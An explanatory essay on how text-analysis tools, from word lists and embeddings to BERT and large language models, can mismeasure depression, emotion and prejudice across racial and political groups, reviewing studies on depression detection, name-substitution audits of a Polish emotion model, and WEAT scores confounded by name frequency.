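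Many earlier studies had found that depressed people write "I", "me" and "my" more often, and psychologists have read this as a sign of self-focus. The link also appeared in the sample as a whole, but it came entirely from the white participants. Among Black participants, the use of "I" was not related to the severity of depression. Black participants used the word more overall than white participants did, and their use varied about as much from person to person, so a lack of variation does not explain why the link was absent.

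For negative emotions, the researchers used software that sorts words into topics based on how often they occur together, and found 23 negative topics linked to depression in the whole sample. For five of these, including self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging, the link held among white participants but not among Black ones. For the other 18, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. These results do not prove the groups were alike, but they are more limited than Gupta's summary in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, which says that the linguistic signs of depression "seem to be absent" from Black people's posts.

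The researchers then trained models on each group's posts separately to predict the questionnaire score, and tested each model on both groups. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual scores.

| Model | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Word features, trained on white users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Word features, trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT, trained on white users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
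| BERT, trained on Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Training the models on Black users' posts, the usual remedy for a tool that works badly for a group, made no difference. The models still predicted depression better in white users than in Black users. Sunny Rai, the lead author, told Gupta that the team reran the experiment many times because they thought they had made a mistake.

### Four explanations for the failure

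The first model used words, short phrases, LIWC categories and topics, which might miss how Black users express depression. But the second model used BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, and did no better. This makes a poor choice of word features a less likely explanation, although a newer model might find patterns that BERT did not. Neither model used information outside the text, such as tone of voice.

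A shortage of data is a weaker explanation for the gap. About 430 people per group is a small training set, but the same number of white users was enough to reach a correlation of 0.39. Sampling error is also too small to account for the gap, since the margin of error around each correlation is roughly 0.1. The study's results don't rule out that depression shows in more varied ways among Black users, in which case each pattern would be rarer and a larger sample could still help.

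Rai suggested to Gupta that the openness of social media might also discourage Black users from sharing how they feel. Testing this would require private messages or conversations from the same people, but the study contains only Facebook posts. The two groups might differ in income or education as well. Rai and colleagues write that their matching ruled out other variables, but matching on age and gender cannot do that.

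Finally, the PHQ-9 questionnaire may be at fault. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist who was not involved, told Gupta that it may work poorly for some populations, such as Black men. *Refining Black men's depression measurement using participatory approaches* (2021) describes mixed results in validating standard measures among Black men, and research suggesting that African Americans with depression more often experience it as physical complaints. If the PHQ-9 missed much of Black participants' depression, a text tool that detected it correctly would still appear to fail.

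The study includes no second measure of depression, so it cannot directly test whether the questionnaire, the PHQ-9, explains the gap between the correlations of 0.39 for white participants and 0.13 for Black participants. If posts reveal depression equally well in both groups, the PHQ-9 would have to track depression only a third as closely among Black participants to produce that gap. That seems too large a difference to be the whole explanation, particularly as doubts about the questionnaire are strongest for Black men and 76% of the participants were women.

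### Measurement invariance

The question about the PHQ-9 is whether two equally depressed people, one Black and one white, can expect the same score. If so, the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that the relationship between the construct and the score is the same in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the formal definition published by Meredith in 1993:

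$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the person's true level of depression, $g$ is the group, and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Among people who are equally depressed, scores should have the same distribution in every group. Groups may still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from their levels of depression.

The definition applies to text tools as well. A simple model of a score makes it easier to see what can go wrong:

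$$X = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\xi + \epsilon$$

The slope $\lambda_g$ is how much the score rises with each step of depression in group $g$, the intercept $\tau_g$ is the score of someone in that group with no depression, and $\epsilon$ is random error. If we take the questionnaire as the standard, both the slope and the intercept appear to differ between groups for the use of "I". The slope is positive among white participants, while among Black participants it is about zero and scores are generally higher.

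Each difference would produce its own false finding. Suppose "I" words make up 5% of a white user's text at a PHQ-9 score of zero, rising by 0.1 percentage points with each point on the scale, and 7% of a Black user's text at any score. A Black user with no symptoms would then use a higher share of "I" words than a white user with a PHQ-9 score of 15, well into the range of serious depression. A study that used "I" words to compare average depression between the groups would conclude that Black users are more depressed. A study that used them to test whether losing a job causes depression would find no effect among Black users, however large the effect really was.

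To check a questionnaire, researchers fit this kind of model to the answers to each question. They first let the slopes and intercepts vary between groups, then require equal slopes, then equal intercepts as well, and check whether the model still fits. The results for the depression questionnaire are mostly reassuring. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* found it invariant across six ethnic groups in the Netherlands, although an earlier Dutch study had found that the question about moving slowly or being restless worked differently for Surinamese and Dutch men. NNPHI's *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* summarises an American study of the eight-question version across age, gender, education and race. The study found differences in about 24% of cases, just below the usual limit of 25%. Neither result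 is conclusive for Black Americans on Facebook, but both make it less plausible that the questionnaire fails completely.

Researchers rarely run such tests on text tools. The tools usually produce one number, so researchers have no separate questions to compare and need an independent measure of the construct in each group.

### Whether newer language models carry over better

Large language models take account of context, which could help them avoid mistakes like the one with "lol". *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested several emotion tools on tweets from Los Angeles, comparing tweets with many features of African American English to tweets with few or none. People labelled 875 tweets, and for those with many dialect features, the researchers used only labels from African American annotators who knew the dialect.

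SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier built on BERT, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. If 20% of tweets in each of two neighbourhoods were angry and SpanEmo caught 80% of them, it would label 36% of all tweets as angry where everyone writes general American English and 64% where everyone writes African American English. GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, made far fewer false alarms, but it made them 2.8 times as often in African American English and missed joy four times as often. Adding worked examples to the prompt barely changed its overall performance.

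These ratios are rough. Only three annotators were African American, and the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of only 0.05, which probably raised SpanEmo's false alarms for both kinds of tweet. Their measure of dialect also included some profanity, and the tools' labels were more closely associated with profanity than the African American annotators' labels were. Part of the gap may therefore come from swear words that the tools labeled as anger and these annotators did not.

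Across 2.7 million tweets, several of the tools also found more anger in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (median correlation 0.27). Dorn and colleagues treat this as the tools reproducing a stereotype. The false alarms make that likely, but the neighbourhood figures alone cannot prove it, because nobody labelled enough tweets to establish how angry each neighbourhood really was. This result excludes GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers could afford to run on only 2,500 tweets.

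*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compares GPT-4o-mini with a smaller model trained on transcripts of clinical interviews. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall and had a smaller gap between men and women, but gaps between racial groups remained. Neither a prompt telling it to treat people equally nor additional examples reliably reduced them. The transcripts included only nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression. Changing the classification of one of those three Hispanic participants moves the group's sensitivity by 33 percentage points, so the study cannot establish how large the racial gaps are or whether GPT-4o-mini narrowed them.

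*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids having to find equally depressed people in two groups by testing GPT-4o and Qwen3 on English and Chinese versions of the same social media posts. The models assigned each post one of four levels of depression. Overall accuracy was similar in the two languages, but the models underestimated severity considerably more often in Chinese. Because the posts had the same meaning, real differences between English and Chinese speakers cannot explain the gap. A researcher who used either model to compare the two populations could find less severe depression among Chinese speakers even if there was no difference.

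Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and their error rates may be lower. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes another way to run such tests, in which language models write texts while playing people with a specified psychological profile and background. The researcher chooses the intended level of depression and can hold it constant while varying the group. But the texts are only a model's imitation of how a depressed Black or white person writes. If the model was trained mostly on posts in which depressed people use the word "I" more often, it may reproduce that pattern for every group, and a tool could pass the test but still fail on posts by real people.

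## Political bias in an emotion model trained on human ratings

A tool's errors can depend on whom a text mentions as well as on who wrote it, which matters for studies that compare how newspapers or social media users talk about rival parties. In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) tested a Polish emotion model that their own laboratory had built for research. The model generally gave lower scores to politicians of the governing coalition than to their opponents, even in sentences about groceries and favourite colours.

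### How the model learned to score emotion

The laboratory collected about 1.2 million Polish texts written by journalists, politicians, campaign groups and ordinary users on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, then selected 10,000, most of them emotional. Twenty psychology students rated these texts for six emotions, arousal, and valence (how positive or negative a text is), with five students rating each text. The students were 24 years old on average, and 80% were women. Their instructions were to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it.

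The researchers then took a language model already trained on Polish and adjusted it to match the ratings. On texts held back from training, its valence scores correlated with the students' ratings at 0.87, an excellent result by the usual standard of agreement with human labels.

### Scoring the same sentence with different names

The audit used name substitution, in which the researcher changes only the name in a sentence and treats any change in the score as bias. Plisiecki and colleagues took 24 well-known politicians from national trust polls in late 2023 and scored each name alone, in eight neutral sentences, and in eight political sentences. The preprint of the audit, *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024), lists the sentences, including a neutral one in which the politician goes to the store to buy groceries and a political one in which the politician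 promises more money for public education.

The table gives each opposition group's valence score minus that of the governing United Right coalition, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Name alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
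| New Left | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The regressions behind these figures cover only 22 politicians, adjust for gender, and give more weight to politicians who appear often in the training texts. The margins of error are wide. For names alone, the Civic Coalition's gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 9 points, and the New Left's gap is not distinguishable from zero. The researchers also reshuffled the scores among the politicians 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce a pattern this strong. The p-values were 0.008, 0.049 and 0.018 for the three columns, but the first rises to 0.051 without the adjustment for gender. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a political pattern.

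The adjustment also hides an odd gap between the governing coalition's women and men. The only two women in the sample, Elżbieta Witek and Beata Szydło, both belonged to the coalition. In the regression on names alone, they score almost ten points above the coalition's men and above the average for every opposition group, so the coalition's low scores come from its men. Judging by the weights, the two women accounted for only about 4% of the coalition's mentions in the training texts, so the model had little chance to learn about them from the ratings.

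### Whether the raters caused the gap

To find the source of the bias, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 texts (under 6% of the training set) that mentioned any of the politicians and trained a second model on the rest. The Civic Coalition's advantage fell from 5.8 points to 1.6 for names alone, from 3.7 to 0.9 in neutral sentences and from 2.3 to 0.8 in political ones. None of the three patterns remained statistically significant, although Third Way kept a 3.7-point advantage for names alone. The first model had probably learned much of the gap from those 459 texts and their ratings.

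It is harder to tell whether the ratings or the texts were responsible. Plisiecki and colleagues think the students rated texts more negatively when they disliked the politician mentioned. But posts that mention ministers may be more hostile because governments attract criticism. In that case, a model trained on accurate ratings would also learn to associate ministers' names with negative emotion, and deleting the posts would also remove the association.

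The researchers argue against this second explanation because the average rating of the texts mentioning a politician did little to explain that politician's score. However, the same students produced those ratings, so the averages reflect both hostile language in the texts and any dislike the students felt. A weak relationship therefore counts equally against both explanations. The researchers also cite the students' moderate agreement (0.60, where 1 is perfect) as a sign that the ratings were subjective. But averaging five ratings removes much of the disagreement, so the disagreement is unlikely to have produced a consistent lean.

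Public trust in each politician did not explain the gap either, which suggests that the model had not simply absorbed national opinion. Five months after the rating, 15 of the 20 students answered two questions about their politics. All 15 agreed that gay people should be free to live as they choose, while on reducing income differences they split evenly between agreement, disagreement and neither. Raters with these views might be expected to favour the New Left over the Confederation, but the model scored the Confederation's politicians more favourably, both on names alone and in neutral sentences. The preprint suggests that the students disliked the government more than they favoured any ideology, which is plausible, but the survey had no question about this.

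An Austrian experiment by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer, reanalysed by Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, provides better evidence that raters respond to political names. Ten coders read 200 statements on immigration from party manifestos, each with a randomly chosen party label or none. Attributing a statement to the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" rating by 22 percentage points. Attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made a negative rating more likely, and the labels of the two centrist parties made no difference. Because the labels were random, the wording of the statements cannot explain these effects. A similar experiment could settle the Polish case by having new raters read the 459 texts with the names hidden and comparing their ratings with the originals.

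### Name substitution before and after the Polish audit

Economists used the method before computer scientists did. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with names that suggested the applicant's race and counted the callbacks.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested emotion tools using eleven sentence templates, such as "The conversation with … was heartbreaking". They filled the gap with first names common among African Americans or European Americans, or with pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad". Fifty teams in a competition to score emotion in tweets ran their systems on the 8,640 resulting sentences without knowing what they were for. Depending on the emotion,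 75% to 86% of the 219 systems consistently gave one gender higher scores, and 76% to 92% consistently gave one race higher scores. On anger, 28 of 46 systems scored sentences with African American names higher and 7 scored them lower.

The differences were mostly small, averaging 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. With 1,584 gender comparisons per system, even a tiny gap is statistically significant if it is consistent.

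Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. It showed small gaps too, so the labelled tweets contained some bias. But its racial gaps were tiny and ran in the opposite direction to those of most teams' systems. The common racial pattern probably came from other resources the teams had added, such as word embeddings and emotion lexicons, so a biased score does not by itself show that the raters were biased.

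Later audits of language models found political gaps similar to the Polish one. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and ran seven models on them in six languages. The models' sentiment labels were more positive for politicians of the left and centre and more negative for the far right. When the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones matched for gender, age and country, most of the gap disappeared and accuracy rose slightly in most cases.

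In a larger audit covering 16 models and 984 politicians, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) found bias in the same direction, with stronger effects in larger models. On average, left-wing and centrist politicians scored 0.09 standard deviations above right-wing ones, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between names in the same sentence. A gap of that size hardly matters for one label, but it could distort a comparison of parties. The audit included only models that anyone can download, so its figures may not hold for GPT or Gemini. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that models also voted differently on the same motion depending on which party it was attributed to.

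Other audits found less bias, or found that the result depended on how the test was set up. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who registered their plan in advance and changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants mattered about as much as the names did. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found consistent preferences in six models, but the size of those preferences depended heavily on the sentence. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports the same problem with templates, based on rewordings as small as an added exclamation mark. The eight neutral sentences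 used in the Polish audit are therefore a rather small sample.

The Polish audit does avoid one common difficulty, because a famous politician's party is a matter of public record. First names, by contrast, are uncertain signs of race or class, a problem that *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys at length.

### When a name is information

Name substitution assumes that the right score stays the same when the name changes, which is not always true. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) swapped names in real online comments. They point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. Changing other words can cause the same problem. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) notes that changing "black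 power" to "white power" can turn an acceptable comment into a toxic one.

One of the political sentences in the Polish audit changes meaning depending on which politician it names. In it, the politician criticises the government's foreign policy, which is routine for an opposition leader. But the list of names includes Mateusz Morawiecki, who was prime minister at the time, so his version describes a prime minister attacking his own government. A careful reader might well judge the emotion in that version differently. The neutral sentences are better evidence, because a sentence about buying groceries expresses the same emotion whoever it names.

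Whether a score difference is an error also depends on what the study measures. If it measures the emotion a text expresses, a lower score for a sentence about one politician's groceries is wrong. If it measures how readers react, the name should affect the score, because people who despise a politician may react badly to any mention of him. The difference would then describe only readers like the raters. The raters were twenty psychology students, who are a poor sample of the Polish public, and the instructions had not asked for their reactions.

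In a study of party positions, knowing the party's name can help coders interpret a statement. One of the Austrian statements reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", which could mean many things. A coder who knows that the Freedom Party wrote it could reasonably infer that it means fewer immigrants. But if a study is meant to test whether the Freedom Party has softened its position, a coder who relies on the party's reputation will tend to find that it has not, whatever the new manifesto contains.

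Auditors can reduce the ambiguity by writing sentences that have the same correct label whichever politician is named. In their 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues used sentences such as one in which financial disclosures reveal a politician's undisclosed business ties, which is a conflict of interest for anyone. They still concede that some of the differences they measured may reflect knowledge about the world rather than unfairness.

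### How a study could find hostile newspapers that are not hostile

Suppose a researcher compares how two newspapers cover the government and the opposition, using 2,000 sentences about each side from each paper. A balanced panel of readers would give both sides an average valence of 46 in both papers. The model scores every sentence that names a government politician 2.3 points too low, the same gap the Polish audit found for the Civic Coalition in political sentences. Paper A names a politician in 80% of its sentences. Paper B often uses words like "ministers" and "officials" instead, and names a politician in 30%.

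| | Opposition score | Government score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 46.0 | 44.2 | 1.8 |
| Paper B | 46.0 | 45.3 | 0.7 |

If individual sentence scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of each gap is about 0.3, so both gaps and the difference between them are statistically significant. The researcher would report that both papers are hostile to the government and that Paper A is more hostile, but the first finding comes from the model and the second from how the papers use names.

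Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal its political bias. In Paper A, the bias accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in scores, so it barely affects the correlation with human labels. If the test labels had the same bias, the correlation would not show it at all.

A simple check is to replace every name with the same phrase, such as "the politician", and score the sentences again. Here both gaps would disappear. In real articles, the researcher would also have to mask party names and titles such as "prime minister", and sentences where the name matters would lose some of their meaning.

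### The case for and against word lists

Plisiecki and colleagues discourage using models like theirs for research. They suggest word lists as a less accurate but safer alternative, or at least as a check on a trained model's results. People rate the words on such a list one at a time, without reference to any politician, and most of the words have no political content. Anyone can also read the ratings and correct a suspicious one, which is impossible with the millions of numbers inside a language model.

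This is good advice for the invented newspaper study. An ordinary word list contains no politicians' names, so changing a name cannot change the score unless the surname is also a listed word, as "Savage" might be. A word list therefore passes the name test however badly it measures emotion. The word lists that ranked American counties the wrong way round contained no names either. A word list's errors can still differ between parties. A party that campaigns on crime and hospitals will use more words like "murder" and "cancer" than one that campaigns on tourism, even if both are equally cheerful about their plans.

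Word lists can also be biased against groups. According to *Automated Ableism* (2023), adding terms for disability to a sentence lowered its sentiment score by 0.25 in VADER and 0.21 in TextBlob, two popular tools based on word lists. The published version of the Polish audit warns against assuming that word lists are free of bias, so calling them "ideologically neutral" would overstate its advice.

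Word lists are also less accurate. In a follow-up paper, *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, Plisiecki (2026) compared tools on the Polish texts. A word list's valence scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.57, compared with 0.88 for a trained language model. A researcher with many texts might accept the lower accuracy if the list's errors were unrelated to party, but there are reasons to doubt that. Simple lists ignore negation, for example, so an opposition party that often says "not honest" or "no hope" about the government would seem more positive than it is.

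Plisiecki's own solution is a network that receives the emotional value of each word and the grammar of the sentence, but not the words themselves, so it cannot learn a bias against a particular name. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings and showed no significant differences between parties, but this is limited evidence because the test included so few politicians. In political sentences, the Civic Coalition's advantage was 0.6 points, give or take about 2, so it could still be as large as the original 2.3. An English version of the network handled simple negation, scoring "I am happy" at 0.68 and "I am not happy" at 0.43. But it also gave 0.43 to "I am happy, and not tall", so a party that often uses the word "not" could still score as more negative than its rivals.

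## Word embeddings as a measure of racial prejudice

The Polish model scored individual texts, so its makers could compare its scores with ratings by people who had read them. Other researchers measure prejudice by training a word embedding on all the text from a place or period, then calculating how close the names of a minority group lie to unpleasant words. With no human-labeled texts for comparison, researchers have mostly validated these scores against surveys and census data.

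### From word positions to a prejudice score

A word's list of numbers in an embedding is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two words by the angle between their arrows. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The fraction equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

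Real vectors have a hundred numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "Emily" has the vector (4, 3), "Lakisha" has (3, 4), "wonderful" has (1, 0) and "nasty" has (0, 1). The name vectors have length 5 and the adjective vectors have length 1, so the similarity of "Emily" to "wonderful" is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 1) = 0.8.

| | Similarity to "wonderful" | Similarity to "nasty" | Difference |
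|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lakisha | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, subtracts Lakisha's difference from Emily's, which gives 0.4. A positive score means that the white name is closer to pleasant words than the Black name is. For a list of white names $X$, Black names $Y$, pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$, the formula is

$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

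where $s(w)$ is a name's average cosine similarity to $A$ minus its average cosine similarity to $B$.

Researchers often report an effect size $d$ instead, which is the gap between the two groups' average $s(w)$ divided by the standard deviation of $s(w)$ across all the names. To test significance, they repeatedly split the names into two groups at random and count how often the gap is larger than the one between the original groups.

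### What the founding studies claimed

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled the WEAT on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the IAT, people sort words or pictures, and psychologists interpret faster responses to some pairings, such as white faces with pleasant words, as implicit bias. Caliskan and colleagues used an embedding trained on 840 billion words from the web. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), and white names more strongly than Black names (d = 1.41 for the longest list of names). By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. They left out some Black names because these were too rare in the corpus.

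They concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". They also suggested that researchers could use the WEAT to compare the biases of demographic groups and, if further tests supported it, to study people of the past.

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used a similar measure to follow American attitudes through the twentieth century. Using existing embeddings for each decade, they compared 20 common Asian surnames with white ones. In 1910 the adjectives closest to the Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "hateful", while in 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive". The link between the surnames and words for outsiders weakened steadily over the century, which they attributed to changing attitudes. To validate the method, they showed that embeddings track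 census data on who does which job and people's ratings of stereotypes. They cautioned that published text may not reflect popular attitudes, especially in the earlier decades.

### Racial prejudice in 214 metropolitan areas

Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, tested whether the WEAT can compare places. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets for a good embedding, so the researchers first trained a shared one with the program Word2Vec on about a million tweets, drawn equally from every area. They then trained it further for each area separately, on 500,000 local tweets, and calculated a WEAT score with Caliskan and colleagues' lists of names and of pleasant and unpleasant words. They did this five times and averaged the scores.

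They compared the scores with five other measures. Two came from visitors to a website that offers the IAT, and measured their implicit bias and how much more warmly they said they felt towards white people than Black people. Two came from a national survey of white residents, and measured racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action. The fifth was residential segregation. The table gives the relationship between the WEAT score and each measure, in standard deviations. Without controls, this is the ordinary correlation. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

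| | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for share of Black residents | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Warmer feelings towards white people | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

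The WEAT was significantly related to all five measures, with or without the standard controls for poverty, education, population, density, the share of rural households and the region of the country. However, three of the relationships were in the opposite direction from the one expected. In places where tweets seemed more anti-Black, white residents had less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action, and neighbourhoods were less segregated.

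The last column controls for how often Black names appear in an area's tweets, as a share of all the names on the lists, and none of the relationships remains significant. Van Loon and colleagues concluded that the original correlations were spurious and that the WEAT was "just a noisy proxy" for the rarity of Black names.

That is convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell by about three-quarters. It is less certain for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with either the standard controls or name frequency, but is significant only with the standard controls. The sample of 214 areas is too small to rule out that the WEAT contains a little information beyond name frequency. But that information isn't clearly about prejudice, since the segregation coefficient has the wrong sign.

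### Why rare names look disliked

People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near one another. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, regardless of what people write about the people who have them. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas with fewer Black residents, so the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) shows more prejudice there.

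In the earlier example, suppose the first number in each vector is larger for common words and the second is larger for rare words. "Emily" would then resemble "wonderful" because both are common, and "Lakisha" would resemble "nasty" because both are rare. In another city where the two names appear equally often, they would have the same vector. The score would be zero instead of 0.4, even if people wrote exactly the same things about people named Lakisha in both cities.

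Van Loon and colleagues inferred this mechanism from correlations between areas, but experiments also support it. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so an accurate measure of gender bias would have found no pattern. Embeddings trained on the shuffled text still placed common words closer to male words than to female ones. The researchers attribute this to male words also being more common. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

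Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, kept the text in order but reduced the frequency of "he" by deleting random sentences containing it until about 10,000 uses remained. This should not change the kind of sentence the word appears in. In GloVe, the embedding method that Caliskan and colleagues used, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess". Changing the frequency of "european" similarly affected how strongly thousands of words leaned towards "african".

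GloVe showed the strongest distortion. In one version of Word2Vec, changing the frequency of "he" mainly affected the scores of common words. Van Loon and colleagues used a different version of Word2Vec, so these experiments show that frequency alone can change a score, but not how much it affected the scores from the tweets.

### Why outside evidence did not reveal the problem

WEAT scores agreed with two independent measures, implicit bias and warmth, which usually counts as good evidence of validity. But a likely reason for the agreement is that the averages for both measures included Black participants, who tend to show less bias in favour of white people. Both averages would then be higher where few Black people live, as the WEAT score is. The two measures also agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.89), but this adds little reassurance because the same people completed both in one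 sitting.

The answers on resentment and affirmative action came only from white residents, whose attitudes may well be more hostile in areas with large Black populations. That would explain the wrong signs. A researcher with only the IAT data would not have had this warning.

The standard controls failed because they did not include racial composition. Controlling for the share of Black residents helped, but implicit bias and warmth remained significant. The census share only approximates how often Black names appear in tweets, which also depends on who uses Twitter and whom they write about. To remove the error, the researchers had to know about it and measure its cause directly.

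The same doubt applies to the trend in Asian stereotypes. As the Asian population of the United States grew, Asian surnames probably became more common in print, which could have moved them away from words like "barbaric" without any change in attitudes. Garg and colleagues point out that the link with outsider words also weakened when there was little Chinese immigration, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But newspaper coverage of a war in Asia can also make the surnames more common. Comparing the trend with the frequency of the 20 surnames in each decade would be a better test.

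### Whether text alone can identify a construct

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, argue that the problem extends well beyond word frequency. Their title refers to the habit of relabeling a geometric property, such as cosine similarity, as a social concept without enough validation. They support their argument with a non-identification result, a proof that the available data cannot determine the quantity a researcher wants.

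The proof assumes that two kinds of hidden factor produce a text: the construct, such as hostility, and nuisance factors, such as topic and style. It also assumes that the factors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the software learns only from the texts, with no labels. If the only two factors are hostility and topic, the texts form a round cloud of points, with one factor on each axis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the cloud looking the same, but each new axis is a mixture of hostility and topic. Both sets of axes explain the texts equally well, so the software cannot identify the hostility axis from the texts alone.

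This proves that a good fit to the texts does not guarantee a pure measure of the construct, but not that any particular score is contaminated. It has limited relevance to the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares words by the angles between their vectors, because rotating an embedding leaves those angles unchanged.

Another of Li and colleagues' arguments applies more directly. Suppose an ideal embedding kept the construct $c$ and the nuisance factors $z$ in separate parts of each vector. Cosine similarity would still combine them:

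$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}$$

If two posts take opposite views of a group ($c$ = 1 and −1) but share a topic ($z$ = 3 for both), their similarity is still (−1 + 9) / 10 = 0.8. In the regional study, word frequency was one such nuisance factor.

Real studies rarely depend on text alone. The lists of pleasant and unpleasant words already set the direction the WEAT measures, and human ratings of hostility could show which axis in the cloud is hostility. The proof is therefore a reason to validate embedding measures rather than abandon them. Li and colleagues propose a "validity card" for reporting the evidence. But outside evidence helps only if it separates the construct from the nuisance factors. Average IAT scores could not do this because they also varied with racial composition. A better test would compare areas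 where Black names are equally common but prejudice differs.

### Subtracting the score of a neutral rewrite

Li and colleagues also propose a way to remove nuisance factors, which they call counterfactual neutralization. A language model rewrites a text to take out the construct and keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's:

$$\hat{C}=f(e_{\text{obs}})-f(e_{\text{base}})$$

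Suppose a hostile post about a politician's tax plan scores 0.5 for hostility, and a polite version with the same name and the same plan scores 0.3. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a corrected score of 0.2. If the politician's name raised both scores equally, the subtraction cancels its effect.

The method depends on the rewrite changing only the construct being measured. A language model that removed the hostility from a post in African American English might also turn it into standard English, and the difference in scores would then partly reflect the change in dialect. Even if the rewrite changed only the construct, the nuisance factors would not cancel exactly with cosine similarity, because they also affect its denominator.

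Li and colleagues did not test the method. Their worked example, which measures gratitude in Reddit comments, covers two other checks. In one, topic and style predicted 78% of the variation in the gratitude score. They treat such overlap as a warning sign, but it is hard to avoid here because they derived the topics from the words in the comments, and the main sign of gratitude is itself a word, "thanks".

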